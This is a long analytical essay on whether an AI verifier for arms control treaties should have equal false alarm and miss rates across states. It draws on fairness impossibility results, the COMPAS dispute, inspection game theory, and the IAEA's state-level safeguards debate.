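Writing in a second language can trigger false alarms even when software reads every word correctly. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers, but few of those by American eighth-graders. They tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Those detectors are now old, and the OPCW's advisers do not propose using anything like them. But many governments have to submit declarations in a language that is not their own, so a verifier that treated unusual or formulaic wording as suspicious could make a similar mistake.

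An overall error limit could hide such a gap. Suppose that 90% of the entries in a pilot are in English, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are in Arabic, with an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

The system would pass a limit of 1%, although it misread Arabic entries ten times as often as English ones.

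## What would equal error rates mean between states?

Equal error rates would mean that a compliant site has the same chance of a false alarm in every state, and that a real violation has the same chance of going unnoticed. Alarms could still be more reliable in some states than in others. If one state breaks the treaty more often than another, a verifier that catches some violations but also raises some false alarms cannot have the same false alarm rate, the same miss rate and the same share of correct alarms in both. Researchers proved this while studying software that scores people, such as criminal defendants, and the arithmetic also holds for treaties. The fairness criteria are harder to apply to treaties, because a treaty has few parties and nobody knows how often they cheat.

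### Six kinds of equality

The table adapts definitions from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). P stands for probability.

| Criterion | What must be the same in each state | Whom it mainly protects |
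|---|---|---|
| Equal alarm rates | P(alarm) | The state that would otherwise attract the most alarms, deserved or not |
| Equal false alarm rates | P(alarm, given compliance) | States that comply |
| Equal miss rates | P(no alarm, given a violation) | Rivals of a state that cheats |
| Equalized odds | P(alarm, given compliance) and P(no alarm, given a violation) | Complying states and the rivals of cheating ones |
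| Equal predictive value | P(violation, given an alarm) | Governments that have to act on alarms |
| Calibration within each state | P(violation, given a score of s) = s, for every s | Governments that read the scores |

Equal alarm rates are the easiest criterion to check, because nobody needs to know which alarms were right, but they are also the hardest to defend. Suppose a verifier runs 10,000 checks in each of two states, with 100 real violations in State A and 500 in State B. A perfect verifier would raise 100 alarms in State A and 500 in State B, which breaks the rule. To equalize the rates, it would have to leave 400 violations in State B unflagged, raise 400 false alarms in State A, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues reject the criterion for loans partly for this reason. They also object that it allows careful decisions about one group and careless ones about another, as long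 as the totals match, which can easily happen when there is little training data on the second group. An AI verifier could also have little training data on some states.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version of equalized odds, called equal opportunity. It requires equal treatment only among people with the favorable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. Under a treaty, the favorable outcome is compliance, so the equivalent would be equal false alarm rates, with no condition on misses. That would satisfy a complying state but would not reassure its rival.

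A verifier can have equal predictive value across states without being calibrated, or be calibrated without having equal predictive value. For example, a calibrated score might have an alarm threshold of 20%. If all the alarms in State A have scores of 30%, while half of those in State B have scores of 30% and half have scores of 90%, the predictive value is 30% in State A and 60% in State B. Each score is still accurate in both states.

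### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova found an equation that links the error rates, the predictive value and the base rate. Let p be the base rate, FPR the false alarm rate, FNR the miss rate and PPV the predictive value. In N checks, the verifier raises

true alarms = p × (1 − FNR) × N

false alarms = (1 − p) × FPR × N

There are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for every true one. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives

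((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and solving for the false alarm rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two states have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, only the first factor can differ between them. It is larger for the state with the higher base rate, so that state must have the higher false alarm rate.

In the example of 10,000 checks per state, State A's base rate is 1% and State B's is 5%. If the predictive value is 50% and the miss rate is 10% in both states, the verifier catches 90 of State A's 100 violations and raises 90 false alarms among its 9,900 compliant cases. In State B, it catches 450 of 500 violations and raises 450 false alarms among 9,500 compliant cases. The false alarm rate is therefore about 0.9% in State A and 4.7% in State B.

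The parties could instead let the predictive value or the miss rate differ:

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.9% | 10% | 50% |
| State B, with a different false alarm rate | 4.7% | 10% | 50% |
| State B, with a different predictive value | 0.9% | 10% | 84% |
| State B, with a different miss rate | 0.9% | 83% | 50% |

The last row would be absurd in practice because the verifier would miss most violations in the state that commits more of them. The realistic choice is between equal predictive value and equalized odds. With equalized odds, compliant sites in both states face the same risk of a false alarm, but half of the alarms about State A are false, compared with 16% of those about State B. A government that took every alarm equally seriously would be too suspicious of State A.

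Under the identity, a state with more violations must have more false alarms only if the parties insist on equal predictive values and equal miss rates, or if they apply one threshold to scores calibrated within each state. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the second case for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer misses. Separate thresholds could equalize an error rate, but the same probability of a violation would then trigger an alarm in one state and not in the other.

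The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, quotes an earlier observation, from a 1976 paper by Hunter and Schmidt, that two similar definitions of fairness almost always conflict.

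### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, which does not depend on a threshold. Applied to a treaty, their three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each state, that compliant sites have the same average score in both states, and that violations do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the states have equal base rates of violation. A score that meets them approximately must come close to one of these exceptions. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with human analysts would not avoid the conflict.

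Two states that never violate the treaty have equal base rates of zero, but this exception has little practical use because every alarm about either state would be false. A verifier cannot predict violations perfectly when a closed shelter looks the same whether the launcher inside is legal or illegal.

Chouldechova's identity also allows equal predictive values and equal false alarm rates without perfect prediction. If the verifier raises no false alarms, the predictive value is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero in both states, even if the verifier misses some violations. Coming close to this ideal reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't change the ratio between the two states' false alarm rates. If the predictive value in the example rose from 50% to 99%, State A would have about one false alarm and State B about five, but State B's false alarm rate would still be 5.2 times as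 high as State A's.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) measures how much unfairness remains when a score does not meet all three conditions. It adds up the miscalibration within groups and the differences in average score, weighting each by how many cases it affects and how well both groups are represented among them. For any score that is calibrated over both groups together, this total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative ones. In the example, State B has 83% of the violations and 49% of the compliant cases, so the difference is 0.34. Making the verifier more accurate shrinks the total, but an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves the unfairness from one criterion to another.

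A small total can still mislead the parties to a treaty. A verifier that gave every site a score of 3%, the average base rate in the example, would be useless. Its mean squared error would be only 0.029, because violations are rare, and the total would be only 0.01. The parties should therefore also compare the false alarm rates as ratios.

These results all take the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption, which makes their model more like a treaty, where governments choose whether to comply. In their two-stage procedure, the designer first equalizes the error rates by randomly changing some of the classifier's decisions, then adjusts each group's rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. Once the base rates are equal, the error rates and predictive values can both be equal across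 groups.

The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. An alarm might bring State A a request for clarification and State B an inspection. State B seems unlikely to sign such a treaty. The model also requires an institution that controls the penalties, whereas in arms control the rival that receives the alarm usually decides how to respond. Penn and Patty's result shows that the conflict is not inevitable when behavior can change, but it does not give rivals a workable way to avoid it.

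### Base rates that nobody knows

Hardt and colleagues assume that researchers can estimate each group's error rates accurately from samples, which is reasonable when both outcomes are common. Chouldechova had records of 6,150 defendants, nearly half of whom were rearrested. But treaty violations are rare, and the known ones are not a representative sample.

Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes three nuclear safeguards cases from the early 1990s that illustrate this. The IAEA had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, which came to light in 1991. Romania's breach became known because a new government reported what its predecessor had done. In North Korea, the IAEA itself found an anomaly that raised doubts about the country's declaration. A base rate calculated from such cases would leave out every undiscovered violation.

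Governments also disagree about what counts as evidence of a violation. In an interview Gevorgyan published as *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that when the agency's board discusses Iran, Western states often concentrate on the areas where Iran does not cooperate, while Russia, China and others emphasize the areas where it does. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly divided over Soviet nuclear tests.

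Such disagreements make equal predictive value a poor basis for a treaty clause. If a verifier has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and State A believes that 5% of the checked cases in State B are violations, State A will conclude that 83% of the alarms are real. If State B believes that only 0.1% are violations, it will conclude that 8% of the alarms are real. Both calculations are correct. Calibration has the same weakness, because comparing a score with the frequency of violations requires knowing that frequency.

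False alarm and miss rates do not depend on the base rate in this way. The parties could in principle measure both on test cases with known answers, however many real violations they suspect. They would need such cases to measure the miss rate for a state that has always complied, because it has no real violations to miss. Its miss rate can only describe what the verifier would do if the state cheated.

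### Sites, facility types and whole states

A single error rate for a state can hide differences between its facilities. In the following invented example, each state has 10,000 checks of compliant sites:

| | Checks | False alarms in State A | False alarms in State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 40 (0.5%) |
| Mobile launcher bases | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 160 (8%) |
| All sites | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

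The overall rates are equal, although a launcher base in State B is four times as likely to cause a false alarm as one in State A. Chouldechova notes that one can apply all these criteria within subgroups, which here would mean comparing silos with silos and launcher bases with launcher bases. But the parties would have to decide which subgroups matter. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Kearns and colleagues that checking a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others. For example, the two states' launcher bases might have equal rates overall but unequal rates in the desert or in winter.

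Calibration raises the same difficulty. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes its defenders' common claim that it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Every case belongs to many groups at once, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose 100 sites in State B each have a score of 20%, and 20 of them are violations, so the score is calibrated for the state. If half of the sites are depots with 5 violations and half are launcher bases with 15, the true risk is 10% at a depot and 30% at a launcher base, so the score is too high for the depots and too low for the launcher bases.

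A verifier can also have the same error rate in every state for each type of facility, yet have different overall rates between states. Suppose its false alarm rate is 1% at silos and 5% at launcher bases. If State A has 90% of its compliant checks at silos and the rest at launcher bases, its overall rate is 1.4%. If State B has 80% at launcher bases and the rest at silos, its overall rate is 4.2%. State B could argue that the verifier penalizes it for the forces it relies on, and State A could reply that State B chose forces that are hard to observe. Comparing error rates cannot settle this argument, so the treaty would have to specify whether equality applies to facilities of the same type or to states as a whole.

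Nuclear safeguards have moved from one of these ideas to the other. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes criteria from 1988 to 1995 that set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility, whichever state it was in. The agency now designs an approach for each state based on six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with the agency and the agency's past experience there. If the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, it can do less checking at some facilities. According to Rockwood, inspections of a power reactor might fall from four a year to one, provided the agency is sure the state has no secret plant for extracting plutonium.

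Two identical reactors can therefore receive unequal scrutiny because the IAEA has drawn different conclusions about the states that own them. In 2012 Russia and other countries objected that this could lead the agency to make political and subjective judgments about states. The IAEA (2014) responded to the debate with a document that includes a section on working practices for consistency and non-discrimination. The parties to an AI-verified treaty could have a similar argument if a state's past conduct affected the verifier's scores. Using past conduct might make the scores better calibrated, but it would also make a compliant site look more suspicious because of what its government did elsewhere.

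The IAEA also shows that a verification body can fix an error rate in advance. When it tests whether nuclear material is missing, it generally sets the false alarm probability at a low value such as 1%. It can do this because it has long records of its measurement accuracy. An AI verifier has no comparable record for each state, so prescribing a 1% rate in a treaty would not ensure that the verifier achieved it.

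Even with equal error rates at every kind of site, a state with more sites would receive more false alarms. If each compliant site independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each month, a state with 40 sites has a 4% chance of at least one that month, and a state with 400 sites has a 33% chance. This matters if a single public accusation can damage a treaty. To give both states the same monthly chance, the operators would have to cut the false alarm rate per site in the larger state to about a tenth. With the same software, they could do that only by raising the threshold for an alarm there, and the verifier would then miss more of that state's violations.

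### Do states have a claim to equal treatment?

One objection is that the criteria were made for people. Kleinberg and colleagues write about individuals who each have something to lose from a wrong decision, which a missile base does not. The citizens of a falsely accused state may suffer if the accusation leads to sanctions or war, but that harm depends on how governments respond to the alarm. It does not follow that the citizens have a moral claim to an equal false alarm rate per site.

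Long, a philosopher, doubts that people have such a claim either. In one of his examples, a teacher grades two groups of 30 students, whose papers each deserve an A or a B. In the first group 20 papers deserve an A, and in the second 10 do. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first group and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each group are correct. So 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A in the first group got a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in the second (40%). A student in the second group who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that this student cannot complain of bias against the group, because the teacher applied the same standard to both.

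Long holds that a procedure is fair when it properly weighs the interests of everyone who might suffer from an error. This normally requires calibrated scores and a single threshold, unless errors do more harm to one group than to another. Equalizing false positive rates would instead require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate.

For treaties, the argument works against only some complaints. If State B has a higher false alarm rate because it has more violations and the scores correctly reflect this, its complaint resembles the student's. It is even weaker in one respect, because State B's government is responsible for all its bases, while the student has no control over the other papers. But if the rate is higher because the developers had few images of State B, the scores exaggerate the risk there, and Long regards such miscalibration as unfair. The training gaps described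 earlier belong to this second case. Testing only the false alarm rates would not distinguish between the two.

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) also warns against generalizing from examples, because fairness may require calibration or equal error rates in one context but not in another. The grading example therefore cannot settle what states owe each other.

One reply to the objection is that states have a legal claim to equality even if they have no moral one. According to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the nuclear test ban gives all parties an "equal right of verification" and an "equal obligation to accept verification", whatever their technical and financial means. It also requires objective information, respect for sovereignty and equal access to the stored data. The United Nations endorsed 16 general principles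 of verification in 1988. One of them, according to Hinderstein's *Principles of Verification* (2003), is that states should carry out verification "without discrimination".

These texts do not mention error rates, and practice does not support reading them so strictly that they require equal ones. One could argue for that reading because the right to verify is worth less to a state whose rival's violations are harder to detect, and the obligation to accept verification is a heavier burden on a state that receives more false alarms. But the test ban's monitoring network can detect smaller explosions in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and the parties still have equal rights under the treaty's terms. Sovereign equality gives a state good grounds to object to a verifier that its rival built from one-sided data, but it does not clearly entitle the state to identical error rates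 when the difference comes from geography or from its choice of weapons.

The second reply rests on consent, so it needs no moral or legal claim. Under another of the UN principles, the parties conduct verification themselves, or an organization does so with their explicit consent. Unlike a defendant given a COMPAS score, a state can refuse to take part, either by staying out of the treaty or by leaving it. Governments have used this power to limit verification before. In Gevorgyan's interview, Rauf recalls that when states negotiated wider powers for IAEA inspectors, they withheld some of what the agency wanted because they saw it as an infringement of their sovereignty. A state that expects a verifier to accuse it wrongly more often than it does a rival also has a reason to limit verification.

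If states consent, a treaty can also treat them unequally in ways that would be hard to defend between individuals. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The nuclear-armed members instead offer the IAEA a list of facilities, from which it selects some to inspect. The parties to an AI-verified treaty could likewise accept a higher miss rate for one state in return for a concession elsewhere. But a government can bargain over a difference in error rates only if it knows the difference exists, and a weak state may accept poor terms because refusing would leave it worse off.

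## Which errors should the parties want to be equal?

If the parties want to deter violations, keeping the miss rate low in every state matters more than making it equal across states. False alarms also weaken deterrence, though usually less than misses do, and they give a complying state a reason to leave the treaty. In one economic model, equal error rates minimize violations, but only if the evidence is equally clear for each state. New START, nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention each provide for a different kind of equal treatment, but none guarantees that both error rates will be equal across states.

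### When does a state comply?

Suppose a state gains b from a violation that the verifier misses, loses c if the verifier catches it, and loses f from a false alarm while it is complying. With a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, its expected payoffs are

complying: −αf

violating: βb − (1 − β)c

The state complies if the first is at least as large as the second:

−αf ≥ βb − (1 − β)c

Moving the terms with β to one side gives β(b + c) ≤ c − αf, so the state complies when

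β ≤ (c − αf) / (b + c)

Let b = 10 and c = f = 4, and take the error rates from the earlier example of two states under one threshold:

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Highest miss rate that deters | Payoff from complying | Payoff from violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2.3% | 15.9% | 27.9% | −0.09 | −1.78 |
| State B | 6.7% | 30.9% | 26.7% | −0.27 | 0.32 |

The two governments have the same motives, but only State A complies. A gap in the verifier's error rates can therefore create a difference in behavior that an observer might blame on State B's character.

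False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding. In the extreme case, a verifier that raised alarms at random would flag a complying state as often as a cheating one, so complying would offer no protection.

False alarms have only a small effect on deterrence in this example. Even with none, the highest miss rate that deters cheating would be 28.6%, still below State B's 30.9%. State B cheats because of the misses, so equalizing only the false alarm rates would not change its decision.

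Having more sites also does little to change a state's incentive to cheat. A state that cheats at one base still receives false alarms about all its other bases, so those alarms harm it equally whether or not it cheats. They do affect whether the state wants to be in the treaty at all, because a government that receives hundreds of groundless accusations may decide that membership does it more harm than good.

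False alarms can do more damage by changing how the rival reacts. Suppose the rival has seen so many false alarms that it acts on only some alarms, chosen at random. To deter State A, it would have to act on at least 86% of them. If a tired analyst dismissed one in five, the rival would act on only 80%, and cheating would be worthwhile for State A.

The model treats a violation as one decision that the verifier checks once. If a satellite made three independent passes over State B's site, the chance of missing a violation on all three would fall to 2.9%, while the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 18.7%. Any miss rate up to 23.2% would then deter a violation, so State B would comply. The extra passes would not help if the verifier made the same mistake on every pass.

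### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied such problems since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited means checks whether another party is following a rule it may want to break. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behavior.

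Avenhaus (2004) derives the compliance condition above in *Applications of Inspection Games*, using different notation. He assumes that a false alarm harms the state less than being caught would, which is realistic because a state can often explain a false alarm. If f were 1 instead of 4, State B's limit would be 28.1%, and State B would still cheat.

Avenhaus then shows that meeting the condition is not enough if the inspector can also choose not to verify. When the state complies, verification brings the inspector nothing except false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop. Once it stops, the state has a reason to cheat, and the inspector wants to resume. In equilibrium the state violates with probability

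1 / (1 + k × (1 − β) / α)

where k is the loss that the inspector avoids by detecting a violation, divided by what a false alarm costs it. If k is 5, State A violates about 0.5% of the time. If its false alarm rate rose to 6.7% with the same miss rate, that would roughly triple, to 1.6%.

The inspector can escape this cycle by always verifying and by credibly announcing its false alarm rate in advance. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits Michael Maschler with introducing it. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false alarm rate that still deters violations. An AI verifier could suit this approach because the parties can fix its threshold in a treaty and it can keep checking without fatigue.

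Leadership does not lead to equal treatment, however. In the example, the inspector would choose these thresholds:

| | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2.43 | 0.8% | 28% |
| State B | 1.86 | 8.7% | 26% |

An inspector that cared only about deterrence and its own costs would accept about eleven times as many false alarms per compliant site in State B as in State A. The miss rates would be nearly equal because the two states have the same motives.

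Another of Avenhaus's models is more forgiving. In it, a violation earns more the longer it lasts, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation with certainty. The verifier makes one check during the year. If b is now the gain from a full year of cheating, the state complies when

c / b > (1 + αf / b) / (2 − β)

With f at 40% of b, the penalty has to exceed 55% of a year's gain to deter State A and 61% to deter State B. The gap in error rates matters much less here because inspectors will eventually visit the site, a final check that a treaty without on-site inspections would lack.

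Officials often criticize these models for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what it would gain by cheating. A harder problem is that nobody outside a government knows its b, c and f. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), *Inspection Games over Time*, Akira Okada separates technical quantities, such as detection probabilities, from political ones. The technical quantities are enough for planning inspections, but any claim about deterrence also requires the political ones. The parties can therefore specify α and β in a treaty but can only guess whether the resulting inspections will deter cheating.

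*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) proves that lie detectors designed for a high detection rate encourage more honesty than those designed for few false alarms. This result is also relevant to treaties, because a declaration is a message that may be false.

### A model in which equal error rates are best

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) examines which fairness rule leads to the least crime when people respond to the rule. In the model, a court receives a noisy signal about each person and may apply a different standard to each group. The groups differ in what their members gain from crime, what they could earn honestly and how much a conviction hurts them.

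A conviction matters to the decision only if crime makes it more likely. Jung and colleagues therefore define the disincentive as

disincentive = detection probability − false alarm rate = 1 − β − α

A person offends when the net benefit of crime, divided by the loss from a conviction, is at least as large as the disincentive. To minimize crime, the court should make the disincentive as large as possible in every group. The threshold that does this depends only on how well the signal separates guilty people from innocent ones. If the signal works equally well for all groups, the best threshold and both error rates are the same for all of them.

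This result challenges the philosopher Robert Long's view that fairness normally calls for one threshold on a calibrated probability of guilt. Such a probability takes account of the group's crime rate, so a court needs less evidence to convict a member of a high-crime group. Using the crime rate may make verdicts more accurate, but it distorts the incentive to behave well, because no individual can change the group's rate. Avoiding this distortion in a treaty would mean applying the same standard of evidence to a state with a bad reputation as to any other.

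### Do its assumptions hold for states?

One of the three conditions Jung and colleagues list for their conclusion is that people respond rationally to the rule. Governments probably do this at least as much as criminals do, since they plan weapons programs over years and know that rivals are watching. The model also allows for some people who would never offend and others who always would. It describes large groups, while each state makes only a few decisions. But the proof treats each group separately and would also work for a rival's estimate of how likely one government is to cheat.

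The court must also observe signals from all groups at the same rate. This condition fails for states, because satellites see a silo more often than a mobile launcher in a shelter. Jung and colleagues partly relax it by adding police who decide how often to inspect each group. The best rule then equalizes error rates among the people the police inspect. For a treaty, that would mean equal error rates among the sites a satellite can see, even if it sees more of one state's sites.

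The remaining condition is that a signal depends only on what a person did and not on the person's group. An AI verifier with a training gap breaks this condition by definition, since State B's harmless sites look more suspicious to it than State A's. The score model used for the two states belongs to a family of cases that Jung and colleagues analyze. The table compares three rules for it, with one common false alarm rate chosen as an illustration:

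| Rule | State | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Disincentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible disincentive in each state | A | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| | B | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| Equal false alarm rates | A | 10.6% | 4.0% | 0.85 |
| | B | 10.6% | 22.7% | 0.67 |
| Equal disincentives | A | 0.6% | 31.1% | 0.68 |
| | B | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 |

The first rule minimizes violations and leaves both error rates unequal. Equalizing false alarm rates slightly weakens deterrence in each state. Equalizing disincentives is the worst of the three. State B's disincentive cannot rise above 0.68, so equalizing them requires lowering State A's. The verifier could do this by missing more of State A's violations, as in the table, or by raising more false alarms about it, but neither would help State B.

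The model also assumes that a wrongful conviction hurts as much as a deserved one and that offenders keep their gains even if convicted. These assumptions may not hold for treaties, because a state can often clear up a false alarm and detection may deprive a violator of its gain. In the compliance model at the start of this section, deterrence is strongest when the threshold is the score that violations produce f / (b + c) times as often as compliant sites do. That ratio varies with a state's stakes, so the best error rates could differ between states even if the verifier could distinguish violations from compliance equally well in both.

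The court in the model also cares only about the crime rate. Over 10,000 checks, the first rule would produce about 1,600 false alarms in State B, and no government would accept that for slightly better deterrence.

Jung and colleagues suggest that when their conditions fail, imposing a fairness rule on the classifier may be premature, and that attention should go to the unequal observations it receives. For an AI verifier, this is an argument for collecting better data about State B before adjusting thresholds.

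### What existing regimes promise

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that limiting partiality was one of about a dozen pressures on negotiators, alongside protecting secrets, saving money and respecting sovereignty. The resulting treaties define equal treatment in terms of things negotiators could count.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Equal quotas do not give equal chances of detection. If one state has 20 bases and the other has 40, ten visits to different bases in each state cover half of the first state's bases and a quarter of the second's. Russia's mobile launchers made the visits even less equal, because they could leave a base before inspectors arrived. However, each side could verify that it had received its full quota, while it could not have verified a detection probability.

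Earlier agreements promised even less. Morić and Korda recall that the United States and the Soviet Union observed the SALT II limits until 1986 without on-site inspections. Each monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, and both agreed not to hide forces in ways that would impede verification. Neither had any say in how often the other's analysts made mistakes.

Nuclear safeguards come closest to equal error rates. The IAEA's older criteria set detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). They also set time limits for detection, from one month for unirradiated material that could go directly into a weapon to one year for material that needed further processing. These goals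 applied to the same material in every state with the same type of agreement, so those states had, in effect, the same target miss rate for that material.

The agency could set such goals because it can choose how many items to measure. If a state has falsified 10 of 100 containers, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones. Checking more items does not compensate for an AI verifier's blind spot in the same way.

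Uniform goals also left a gap because they applied only to facilities that states had declared. Baker notes that the safeguards system of that period repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. This failure is the main argument for looking at each state as a whole.

### The dispute over the state-level approach

In 2001 the IAEA began to replace the uniform criteria with approaches designed for individual states, and by August 2014 it was using the new approaches in 53 states. Governments had many questions, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), they even asked whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use routinely elsewhere.

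Russia was the most persistent critic. At a safeguards symposium in October 2014, its delegation head Grigory Berdennikov praised the old criteria for each type of facility as "universal". He argued in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Berdennikov, 2014) that the new approach could become a way to pressure some countries and reward the loyalty of others. He regarded two of the agency's six factors, a state's cooperation and the agency's experience there, as subjective. He also wanted the agency to disclose where outside information came from and defend it openly before its board, because interested parties might supply false allegations.

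The agency had addressed much of this two months earlier. The IAEA (2013) had listed non-discrimination among the principles of safeguards, and the 2014 document promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It described all six factors as objective. The agency's analysts would work out the technically possible routes to a weapon without judging whether a state intended to take one. The document also said the aim was not to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

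Berdennikov called the document a significant step but said more work was necessary, and the dispute has continued since. At the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, the Russian delegate said that state-level approaches would remain "merely an experiment" until the board had considered a full report on them (Kondratenkov, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

Each side has a point. A state's fuel cycle is a matter of fact, while an assessment of how well the state cooperates depends partly on who makes it. But equal procedures at declared facilities would not protect anyone from a secret plant. Russia also has less at stake on its own territory than it may appear, because the treaty's nuclear-armed members accept safeguards only at selected facilities.

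The same objection would apply to an AI verifier, but the judgments at issue would be harder to see. An inspector's judgment about a state's cooperation appears in a report that the state can dispute, whereas a network may have learned such judgments from the people who labeled its training data. Berdennikov's demand to know where outside information comes from would then also apply to the training data.

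### Spreading inspections across countries

For ordinary chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses weighted random selection. Under Part IX of its Verification Annex, OPCW staff choose sites using weights that reflect what they know about each site and the need for an equitable geographical distribution of inspections. The annex also limits each country's yearly inspections at these plants and at those that handle the least restricted of the listed chemicals to three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20.

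A country with 40 declared sites can therefore receive at most five such inspections a year, enough to cover 12.5% of its sites, while a country with 400 can receive at most 20, enough to cover 5%. These rules spread the burden among countries and protect those with large industries from constant visits, but they also make a violation at any one plant less likely to be detected in a country with a large industry. The parties accepted these unequal chances of detection to keep the burden tolerable.

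### Three positions

One position is that the parties should apply the same instrument, with the same threshold, to every state. Anyone can check that they are doing so, and officials have no room to treat a disfavored state more strictly. Berdennikov's defense of universal criteria rests on this idea, and the model by Jung and colleagues supports it where the instrument measures every state equally well. But the same instrument may work badly in one state. Even if the United States had applied its Nevada formula to every country, it would still have overestimated the yields of Soviet tests.

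Supporters of equal error rates respond that states experience alarms and misses, and have no reason to care whether the software is identical. Error rates also directly affect a state's decision to comply. The objection is that equality may require making the verifier worse for the state it now serves well. No threshold gives State B the error rates of State A, so the parties could equalize the rates only by discarding information about State A. Equal rates also might not deter both states equally. If a violation were worth 25 to State B instead of 10, the highest miss rate that deters it would fall to 13.5%, so even State A's error rates would not deter it.

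One argument for matching inspection effort to risk comes from an earlier arms control analysis that Avenhaus reports, in which effort has to be greater where illegal action is more profitable. In practice, states only partly match effort to risk. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while New START scored 56.8.

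Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks. That explanation fits the treaties between Washington and Moscow, but it fits less well with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 48.8 even though only Iran had to accept the inspections.

Matching inspection effort to risk requires someone to judge the risk, and rivals will disagree about it. It can also go wrong if inspectors simply go where they find the most violations. In the policing model, Jung and colleagues show that this approach can minimize or maximize crime, depending on how potential offenders respond to more inspections. A technical measure of risk, such as how quickly a state could build a weapon from what it has, is easier to defend than one based on the state's reputation.

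These positions conflict less if the parties set maximum error rates instead of requiring equal ones. Suppose they agree that the miss rate must not exceed 25% in any state and the false alarm rate must not exceed 10%. With the payoffs used above, any verifier that meets both limits deters both states. A common threshold of 1.8 would do so:

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms in 10,000 checks |
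|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3.6% | 11.5% | about 360 |
| State B | 9.7% | 24.2% | about 970 |

The parties would use the same instrument for everyone, and they could still send more inspectors where the technical risk was greater. State B could still legitimately complain about receiving 2.7 times as many false alarms. Deterrence gives State B's rival no reason to reduce them, so State B would have to negotiate a separate limit on that ratio or ask for something in return for accepting the imbalance.

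## How can the parties measure a difference in error rates?

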